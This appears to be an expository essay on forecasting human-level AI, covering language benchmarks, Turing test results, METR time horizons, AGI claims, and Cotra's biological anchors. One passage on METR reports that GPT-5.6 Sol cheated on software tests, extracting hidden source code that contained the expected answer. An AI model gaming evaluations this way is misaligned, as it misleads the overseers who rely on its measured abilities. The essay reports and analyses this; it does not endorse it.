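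Other researchers disputed the claim within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked raters to choose between human and machine translations. The raters preferred the human translations more strongly when they read whole documents than when they read isolated sentences. If a machine translates a company's name in two ways, for example, a reader will notice only after seeing both sentences.

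Some of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test had been translated from another language. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found no parity between human and machine translation on text first written in Chinese. It also found that professional translators were better than non-experts at telling the two apart.

By 2018, machines could translate single news sentences from one particular language into another about as well as people could. Good's "nearly perfect" is a higher standard, and nobody has a clear date for it. Tom Kocmi and colleagues subtitled their report on the field's main 2024 contest *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*. "MT" is machine translation, and an "LLM" is a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict text.

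### Pronouns and reading tests

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed a test in 2011 that uses the kind of ambiguity Bar-Hillel had thought hopeless for machines. He named it the Winograd Schema Challenge after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU and came up with the first example. In the best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the machine has to say what "it" is. If "small" replaces "large", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Guessing gives a score of 50%, while people score about 95%.

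Machines improved suddenly. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of six programs at a 2016 competition got 58% on a set of similar problems. One system reached 72.5% on the standard set in May 2019, and another reached 90.1% that November.

GLUE, a benchmark introduced in 2018, averages scores from nine language tasks. By July 2019, models had passed its human score of 87.1. Its replacement, *SuperGLUE* (2019), has eight harder tasks, and at its launch the best model scored nearly 20 points below people. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records that by early 2021 Microsoft's DeBERTa had scored 90.3, against 89.8 for people.

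*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) gives the scores for each task, and DeBERTa scored below people on five of the eight. It made up for these lower scores in its average mostly through one difficult reading task. On SuperGLUE's version of the Winograd schemas, it scored 95.9%, while people scored 100%. Another task, which is close to Bar-Hillel's problem with "pen", is to decide whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. DeBERTa scored 77.5% on it, and people scored only 80%.

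### Programming in ordinary language

Good's other test, programming a computer in ordinary typed language, has no standard human score, so the date a computer passes it depends on the size of the program.

In 2021, Mark Chen and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI tested a model called Codex on 164 short programming problems, for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Each problem included a description in English, and Codex solved 28.8% on its first attempt. OpenAI reported 67% for GPT-4 in March 2023. By late 2025 its competitor Anthropic said that its model Claude had worked alone for more than 30 hours and built a complete messaging app, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.)

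In 2021, therefore, a person could get a short program by describing it in English, though not reliably. By 2025 a person could get a large one this way, if Anthropic's account is right. A programmer in 1962 would probably have been satisfied with much less than a messaging app, so 2023 is a reasonable date for Good's test.

### Five minutes with a stranger

A clear result in Turing's imitation game came later. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), each questioner talked to either a person or a machine. The best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, but real people did so in 66%. In a more controlled experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), the rates were 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people.

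Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, then ran the harder version, in which the questioner talks to a person and a machine at the same time. The 284 participants, who were students and people who signed up online, took turns as the questioner and the human being questioned. After up to five minutes of typed conversation, the questioner had to choose which of the two was human. The table gives the results of 1,023 games.

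| Machine | How often questioners chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

Questioners who couldn't tell the machine from the person would choose the machine as the human half the time. GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the real people did when its instructions gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without the persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor LLaMa passed reliably.

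Turing expected that by about 2000 questioners would identify the machine correctly at most 70% of the time. They identified GPT-4.5 correctly only 27% of the time when it used a persona and 64% when it didn't, so the prediction came true about 25 years late. But the standard was low, since questioners correctly identified even ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, only 77% of the time.

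Questioners made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something strange or told the machine to ignore its instructions. The experiment shows that a machine can pass as a human stranger in a short chat, which is much easier than passing as human through a week of questions from experts.

### Is it understanding?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a program can't learn meaning from text alone. They imagined two castaways on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which replies usually follow which messages, although it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the castaways.

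The octopus copes well with small talk. Then the other castaway writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't invent a useful answer. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between words and something outside language, such as what the speaker intends. They argue that a program that gets only the words has no way to learn that relation.

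This argument includes a prediction about what such programs will be unable to do, and that prediction has held up badly. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and got useless replies, but present-day models answer it sensibly.

One explanation is that text contains a lot of indirect information about the world. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They found patterns inside the model that matched the positions of the pieces, and when they altered those patterns, the model predicted moves that suited the altered board. Othello is far simpler than the world, but the experiment shows that a program can learn about a situation from a record of moves alone.

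Many newer models also learn from images and from the results of running code. Bender and Koller accepted that such data could supply some meaning, so their argument applies less directly to these models than to GPT-2. Their definition of meaning could still rule out understanding in a machine that answers every question correctly. But Good wanted a machine to understand language so that people could teach it and give it instructions, and for that purpose its answers matter more than whether it meets their definition.

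A more practical objection is that high scores can come from shortcuts. Trichelair and colleagues found that simple word associations could solve 13.6% of the standard Winograd sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and something needs repair, and a system can choose the roof simply because people repair roofs much more often than trees. Kocijan and colleagues report that when Elazar and colleagues changed the task's form, training and scoring to remove such advantages, the models' scores fell significantly. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving the schemas doesn't demonstrate common sense, even though Kocijan had built the first system to do much better than chance on them.

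### Games without instructions

Newer evidence comes from a test that uses hardly any language. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games whose rules and goals the player must work out by trial and error. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 without preparation, while every leading model scored below 1%.

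The comparison was harsher than it sounds. For each game, ARC Prize sets the human standard at the second-best of ten first-time players. It then scores the machine on each level by squaring the ratio of that player's actions to the machine's. A machine that finishes a level in ten times as many actions therefore scores only 1% on it.

ARC Prize also studied 160 games played by two models to see why they did so badly. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes one game in which Claude Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth action how to rotate a container and pour paint, but never learned that it had to aim the container before pouring. The models also kept mistaking unfamiliar games for ones such as Tetris. Someone who doubted the models' understanding would have expected roughly these errors.

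Scores rose quickly after that. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A player who finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human standard would also score 62.7%, but Astra may instead have failed some levels completely.

The software around a model affects the result too. Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 7.8% in the official setup and 38.3% with two of OpenAI's own settings. Some of the failures in spring may therefore have come as much from losing earlier reasoning as from poor understanding. Developers may also have become better at preparing models for this kind of game, which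 would make the improvement less general than it looks.

### What has changed since GPT-4?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it could converse, translate, summarise and write short programs on almost any subject, but it could complete only very short pieces of work. Human-level AI did not follow immediately, as it should have if language were the last thing missing.

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures AI models by their "50% time horizon". METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives METR's figures as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

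METR's later figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, or 240 times GPT-4's. By then the test was running out of hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer (METR, 2026). METR does not consider any of these figures reliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were still becoming harder to measure.

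A model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a programmer for two days. It fails half the tasks of that length, and the tasks are self-contained and easy to check. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. These are good reasons to doubt the exact number of hours, but they hardly explain an increase of more than a hundredfold.

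Progress in mathematics has been even more striking. In May 2026 a language model settled a fairly famous open problem for the first time, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis developed with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

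The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct the next day. They used several independent checkers, so an error would go undetected only if all of them missed it.

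Claude's share of the work is harder to determine. Alpöge said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", but he had directed it towards a promising approach, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No human yet fully understands the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether Alpöge qualifies for its $1 million prize.

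Other subjects have no equivalent of Lean's checkers. A few days after Alpöge's announcement, a physicist who had worked with GPT-6 Astra proposed a quantum theory of gravity. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the theory as unverified and contested. The newsletter *Understanding AI* suggests that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

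### Can machines do research by themselves?

A human-level machine should be able to choose a promising question, test its ideas and notice when they fail. METR tested six models on a public competition to speed up the training of a small language model. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1% and 1.5% respectively, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1%. Each model could spend up to $10,000, about four times what METR thinks a 1% improvement costs with human labour.

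Models are more useful when they work with people. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). 80,000 Hours reports that METR credits about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version, so outsiders can't check it.

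The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress has continued at its old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests models on a broader range of professional work, covering eleven fields that include law, biology and chip design. The best model scored 12%, which shows that current models still fail at a great deal of valuable specialist work. The score doesn't show that the model is less capable than an ordinary person, because the test was designed to be difficult for the best models and very few people could do well in all eleven fields.

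### Who says that it has arrived?

Most of the public argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people use for roughly human-level AI but define in very different ways.

Early in 2026 a comment in *Nature* argued that AGI already existed, defining it as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted in Tree of Woe's *Well, That Happened Fast*). After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." Both run companies that profit from enthusiasm about AI, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

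When Huang made a similar claim earlier, he did give a definition, which required only an AI agent that could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. By that definition, AGI could exist and still be unable to do most human work.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sets a much higher standard. In January 2026 he defined AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, including those of Einstein and Mozart, and said that existing systems were "nowhere near" that. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) accepts this definition and agrees that AGI isn't close. In October, Hassabis still placed AGI two or three years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists some of the problems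 he thinks remain, such as learning continuously from experience.

No single person has all the abilities that Hassabis requires. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, addresses this by defining two levels of AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while full AGI also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. To confirm that a machine has reached the minimal level, Legg would give teams of people full access to it and have them search for weaknesses for months.

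Nobody has published a result from such a search. Human-level AI falls between Legg's two levels. Almost nobody could have produced the Riemann proof, but machines' small gains in open-ended research and difficulty learning from experience suggest that they don't yet cover the full range of intellectual work.

### How long is the lag?

A laboratory with $10 million could afford the necessary hardware by 2020, so the lag before human-level AI starts later, when machines came to understand language. By a loose standard, that was early 2021, when models passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE. By a strict one, it was March 2025, when a model was reported to have passed the three-party Turing test. GPT-4's release in 2023 falls between the two.

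On a loose definition, we can accept the *Nature* comment's claim and date the arrival of human-level AI to the beginning of February 2026. On the strict definition, it had not arrived by December 2026, so the lag is still growing.

| Language milestone | Lag if human-level AI arrived in February 2026 | Lag so far if it has not arrived by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, early 2021 | about 5 years | nearly 6 years |
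| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 years 11 months | 3 years 9 months |
| Three-party Turing test, March 2025 | 11 months | 1 year 9 months |

The February date is when the comment appeared, so anyone who accepts its argument should probably date the arrival somewhat earlier and make the lag somewhat shorter. Using Huang's and Brockman's September statements instead would add seven months to each figure in the middle column.

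A different budget could change the answer. If human-level AI has to wait until $1,000 buys computing power equal to the middle estimate for the brain, the hardware condition won't hold until about 2032 and the lag has not begun. The lag also has not begun if the language condition requires a machine to withstand a week of questions from experts, unless some model could already do so and nobody has run the test. Under either requirement, a claim that human-level AI arrived in 2026 would imply a negative lag.

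## What does the inference leave out?

Someone who has a machine that understands language and enough computing for a brain still has to know what to build and how to train it. The rule includes the time needed to work this out in the lag. It also assumes that the computing a mind requires stays constant and that cheap hardware and language understanding arrive separately, but neither assumption fits the past decade.

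### Knowing what to build

Shannon objected in 1963 that ten billion circuit elements are no use to someone who doesn't know how to connect them. In a panel discussion two years earlier, which Muehlhauser quotes, he had explained that a computer can imitate any other machine, but only if someone can describe that machine exactly, and that nobody could describe the brain's circuits or even how the individual parts worked.

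Shannon suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would need a new type of computer, in which groups of components carry out each function and no single component has an identifiable function of its own. He thought designing it might take "very penetrating insights", but that if somebody solved the theoretical problem within a few years, the hardware would probably be available.

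John McCarthy held a similar view. In 1977 he said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that human-level AI would take between five and 500 years.

Armstrong and Sotala would call the Einsteins' work insight and the Manhattan Project's work grind. They point out that companies predict video game release dates fairly well, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Insights are much harder to predict, and nobody can say which ones AI still needs.

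They allow two exceptions. The date is less uncertain if any one of several different insights would be enough. And scanning a human brain and simulating the scan might succeed mostly through steady work, since this copies the brain's design instead of inventing one.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought researchers were writing the wrong kind of program. His *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) described how research on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had in each case begun with an impressive success and then run into unexpected difficulties. A well-known chess program played so badly that a ten-year-old novice beat it in 1960. Translation began with a mechanical dictionary in 1954, and after a decade of work and about $16 million of government money, Dreyfus considered it the field's clearest failure.

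Programs of the time mostly worked through possibilities one by one, following explicit rules. Dreyfus listed three things people do instead. They stay vaguely aware of a whole situation, such as a chessboard, while concentrating on one part of it. They tell which features of a problem matter. They tolerate ambiguity, settling the meaning of a sentence only as precisely as the situation requires. He concluded that the harder kinds of intelligent activity would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer, whose only existing example was the brain.

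Muehlhauser expected to disagree with Dreyfus, but after reading the paper he judged most of its criticisms correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He noticed that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. The difference matters to a forecaster because those methods did stall, but the neural networks that replaced them run on digital computers. Shannon's guess about a new type of computer was wrong in the same way. Neural networks do spread each function across many units, as he had hoped, but those units are numbers in a program.

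In the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) claims that neural networks now outperform people in all of Dreyfus's four fields except problem solving. This overstates progress in translation, where claims of human parity have not held up well on whole documents, but none of the four fields is stagnant now.

### Does cheap computing bring the ideas with it?

Moravec replied to this kind of objection that ideas follow hardware, because researchers can't find out that a method works until they have the computing power to run it. The best-known version of the argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Sutton looked back over 70 years of research on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first tried to build in what people know about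 the subject, but general methods that could use much more computing, chiefly search and learning, eventually worked better.

In image recognition, for example, a neural network called AlexNet won a large contest by a wide margin in 2012. Its main ideas dated from the 1980s. Its makers trained it for about a week on two graphics cards made for computer games, using more than a million labelled photographs. A researcher in 1989 could have had most of the ideas, but not the cards or the photographs.

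Cheap computing can also make a dead end look promising. Muehlhauser quotes a 1984 magazine article about expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists and were then very fashionable. In it, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, two senior AI researchers, complained that these systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques that had become practical as computers got cheaper. They thought significant advances would need breakthroughs in programming. Expert systems saved companies money but did not lead to human-level AI.

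Sutton's argument is about which methods work best in the long run. It gives a forecaster some reason to expect the missing ideas to be found after the hardware arrives, but no estimate of how long afterwards. AlexNet came more than 20 years after its main components. Nobody in 1989 knew how much computing those components required, so a forecaster who saw them then could not have predicted the delay.

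### Running a mind and producing one

The brain estimates are speeds for running a mind. A young child's brain is already very active, but the child can't read a contract or design a bridge until it has spent many years learning. At the middle estimate, 30 years of brain activity come to:

10^15 FLOP/s × 30 years × 31.5 million seconds per year ≈ 10^24 FLOP

A computer just fast enough to run a mind would need 30 years to do this much work. To finish in 100 days, it would have to be about 110 times as fast, or a little over 10^17 FLOP/s. For a government, this moves the hardware date from 2008 to about 2018.

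Training also changes which budget matters. A developer pays for training once and can then copy the result as often as it likes. A human-level AI may have to run on a $1,000 computer before it is useful to most people, but a large laboratory can still pay to train the first one.

The table compares a human lifetime with the training of four language models. OpenAI published the figure for GPT-3, and Meta published the one for LLaMa. Epoch AI estimated the other two because their developers didn't publish figures.

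| | Training compute | Lifetimes of 30 years at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Human, 30 years | 10^24 FLOP | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 20 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (2024) | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 40 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 500 |

On the middle estimate, GPT-4 received about 20 lifetimes' worth of computing and could still complete only very short tasks, so a lifetime of computing was clearly not enough with the methods of 2023. On the high estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-4 received only a fifth of that, which is too little to support the same conclusion.

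One reason for the difference is that a baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. People also learn from much less text. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words in 30 years. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B on about 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), which is more than 30,000 times as much.

Running the finished model takes little computing. A model of this kind needs roughly two operations per token for each of its adjustable numbers, or parameters, and this one has 405 billion. At four tokens per second, a fairly brisk speaking pace, it needs about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That is less than a third of even the low estimate for the brain, yet with a persona this model did well in the five-minute Turing test. A forecaster who considered only the computing needed to run the model would have expected such a machine far too early, because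 training it took about 400,000 times as much computing as the brain does in 100 days on the low estimate.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used training compute to forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is close to human-level AI, though a machine might qualify without being able to do everything a person can.

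Cotra started with an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, and multiplied it by ten to allow for engineers' designs being less efficient than evolution's. She then had to estimate how many operations it would take to train a machine running at that rate with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew this, so she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

One anchor was the brain activity of a human lifetime. Another, at the opposite extreme, was all the computing that animals' nervous systems have done during evolution, which comes to more than 10^40 FLOP. Nearly all of it took place in nematodes, because these tiny worms are so numerous. A third anchor used the amount of information in the human genome.

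Cotra gave most weight to anchors that combined the size of the brain with what researchers knew about training neural networks. Larger networks need more examples. Each example also takes more computation if the machine has to act for a long time before anyone can judge how well it did. Suppose a machine runs at 10^16 FLOP/s and needs 10^15 examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10^31 FLOP. If each lasts an hour, training takes 3,600 times as much. Cotra considered examples lasting from seconds to years.

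She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, which gave her a probability for each possible training requirement. She then projected how much computing a dollar would buy, how many dollars a developer would spend, and how quickly better methods would reduce the requirement. Her probability that transformative AI is possible in a given year is the probability that a developer can afford to train it by then.

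Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, reports the results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In this forecast, understanding language was one of the skills that training would have to produce, not a condition.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). He argued that the date depends on three things, and that forecasters can't predict it without knowing all three. The first is how much computing is available, which they can put on a graph. The second is how much people know about building minds, which is much harder to measure. The third is how much computing people with a given level of that knowledge would need to build a mind, and almost nothing is known about this.

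Yudkowsky compared the method to forecasting from electricity use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers could run on 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He argued that they use operations just as differently. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain makes up for its slowness by doing a vast number of things at once. A spreadsheet running on processors that slow might also need a billion of them, but that would not mean spreadsheets inherently require that much computation. He was confident that a designer with enough knowledge could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than a brain uses.

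Experts have disagreed about how much computing a mind needs. In 1961 Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he still thought it possible. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704.

Cotra's defenders replied that anchors can limit the range of dates without picking out a single one. If repeating all of evolution's computing would almost certainly be enough, the year when it becomes affordable is a rough latest date, because a better design would only make the date earlier. This seems right, but the claim is modest, since that year may be very far off.

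The comparison with electricity is also weak, because supplying a computer with more power doesn't make its programs more capable, while putting more operations into the same training method has repeatedly done so. Operations are therefore a better guide than watts, though not a good one. Yudkowsky's subtitle, *The Trick That Never Works*, is too strong as well. In his main historical example, Moravec expects human-level AI in about 2010, but that was Moravec's date for a supercomputer.

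### Why was the forecast so late?

Cotra's median of 2052 now looks late to most forecasters, and she moved it to 2040 in 2022. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) looks for the mistake, relying on a 2025 review by John Crox. Crox compared the growth rates in Cotra's model and in Tom Davidson's later version with Epoch AI's measurements.

Both models projected that "effective compute" would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. It actually grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, with more computing contributing a factor of 3.6 and better methods a factor of 3.0. Cotra had been fairly accurate about spending and prices, but she had left out the growing length of training runs and had expected methods to improve by a factor of only about 1.3 a year.

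The effect on the date is easy to calculate if the rates stay constant:

**years needed = log(required ÷ affordable now) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)**

The table gives the wait for three different shortfalls.

| Required ÷ affordable now | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 16 years | 9 years |
| 10^12 | 22 years | 12 years |
| 10^15 | 27 years | 15 years |

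Making the requirement a thousand times larger adds about five years at the slower growth rate and three at the faster one, while getting the growth rate wrong moves the middle date by ten years. The strange choice of anchors therefore did less harm than critics expected. Alexander adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so the model gives nearly the same answer with only the most plausible anchor.

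When Crox put Epoch AI's rates into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound and one number was wrong, because 2030 fits what many people in the field now expect. But that agreement doesn't show that the forecast is right, since many of those people base their forecasts on the same trends. A model should also look better after someone corrects it with five years of new data.

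Some critics had noticed the weak point. A blogger called Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue. Alexander disagrees, but he credits Nostalgebraist with noticing that Cotra's estimate of how fast methods improve came mainly from a single paper on image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, objected that she had treated such rates as fixed numbers instead of giving each a range. Ranges would have made an early date look less unlikely.

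In *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a discussion of Alexander's review, one reader suggests another explanation, that social pressure pushed estimates like Cotra's later, perhaps without her noticing. The reader admits this is very hard to test. Social pressure would explain why several of the smaller errors went in the same direction, but chance would explain it too.

Yudkowsky expected some new approach to make such calculations irrelevant. Alexander finds that none had done so by early 2026, and that progress had been smooth enough to measure in effective compute. But Yudkowsky had also argued for an earlier date because either the existing approach would succeed quickly or people would find another one, and the first of those possibilities has held up well.

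### How fast do methods improve?

Algorithmic progress lowers the hardware threshold while computers are still approaching it. If a result takes 10^24 FLOP today and methods become three times as efficient every year, the same result will take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP in five years. At Cotra's rate of 1.3 times a year, it would take about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown retrained well-known image-recognition networks and stopped each one when it matched AlexNet. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had, so the number of operations needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra also considered Katja Grace's earlier study of six fields, then chose a slower rate than either study suggested, because researchers can improve a program directly on a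 known test, but no transformative machine existed to test improvements on. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model.

For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues later estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Alexander thinks the estimates differ because matching AlexNet had become easy, with little left to gain, while there was still plenty of room for improvement at the frontier.

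Hans Gundlach and colleagues questioned what such rates mean in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier estimates implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main innovations on small models, added estimates for the rest, and could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the remainder came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing, so small experiments show little of the gain it brings at large scale.

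| Measurement or assumption | Time for the requirement to halve | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Six fields (Grace, 2013) | 13 to 36 months | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Image recognition (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Cotra's assumption (2020) | about 32 months | 1.3 times |
| Language models (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 8 months (5 to 14) | 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI's rate in Crox's review (2025) | about 8 months | 3.0 times |
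| Small language models (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) | at least 20 months | at most 1.5 times |

Suppose that a developer is short of computing by a factor of 10^12 and that computing grows by a factor of 3.6 a year. The wait is 16 years if methods improve by a factor of 1.5 a year and about nine years if they improve by a factor of 5.3, so disagreement about this one rate can move the date by seven years.

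Better methods have also reduced the cost of a given result more than cheaper chips have, the trend Good's successors followed so closely through Moore's law. Better methods cut that cost to a third each year, while a dollar bought about 49% more computing each year from 2023 to 2025. Together, the two rates make the same result about 4.5 times cheaper every year.

Such steady rates blur the distinction between progress from routine work and progress from insight. The transformer was a new idea, and in 2016 nobody could have said when it would arrive. But thousands of researchers now look for improvements, and their combined discoveries produce progress almost as regular as that of chip engineers. Such a trend can still break. If most of the gain since 2012 came from a single design change, progress over the next ten years may be much slower or faster than the average rate.

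### Language came from computing

Shannon and Bar-Hillel expected that first-rate translation would require a workable notion of meaning or a vast store of knowledge. Developers instead trained large neural networks to predict text, without settling what meaning is. This approach is closer to what Good guessed in 1965.

The amount of computing made a large and measurable difference. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured each model's loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts text better, and found a simple relation:

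loss ∝ (training compute)^−0.05

Ten times as much computing therefore reduces the loss by about 11%. This relation held over many orders of magnitude, and models with modestly lower loss had new abilities. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many parameters. After seeing a few examples, it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic, which GPT-2 mostly could not.

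Machines' understanding of language required more than cheap computing. Developers also needed the transformer and trillions of words of digital text, which the internet supplied, and they had to train the models further, with human help, to follow instructions. If chips had become just as cheap by 1990, researchers would have had very little text to train on, and language understanding might have had to wait for the web. But most of the transformer's advantage appears only with a lot of computing, so even the transformer depended on cheap hardware for its value.

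A connection between the two dates changes how the rule works. Suppose cheap hardware is equally likely to arrive in 2020 or 2026, and language understanding follows four years later, in 2024 or 2030. A forecaster who knows about the connection can date language understanding as soon as the hardware arrives. If the hardware arrives in 2020, a forecaster who treats the dates as independent still thinks language understanding is as likely in 2030 as in 2024. That forecaster also gives a one-in-four chance to hardware arriving in 2026 and language understanding in 2024, which the four-year gap rules out.

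If understanding language depends on computing, Good's two conditions give much less protection against error than they seem to, because a mistake about the price of chips moves both dates in the same direction. If the conditions were independent, the mistake would affect only the computing date, and often wouldn't change the forecast because the language condition would be met later anyway.

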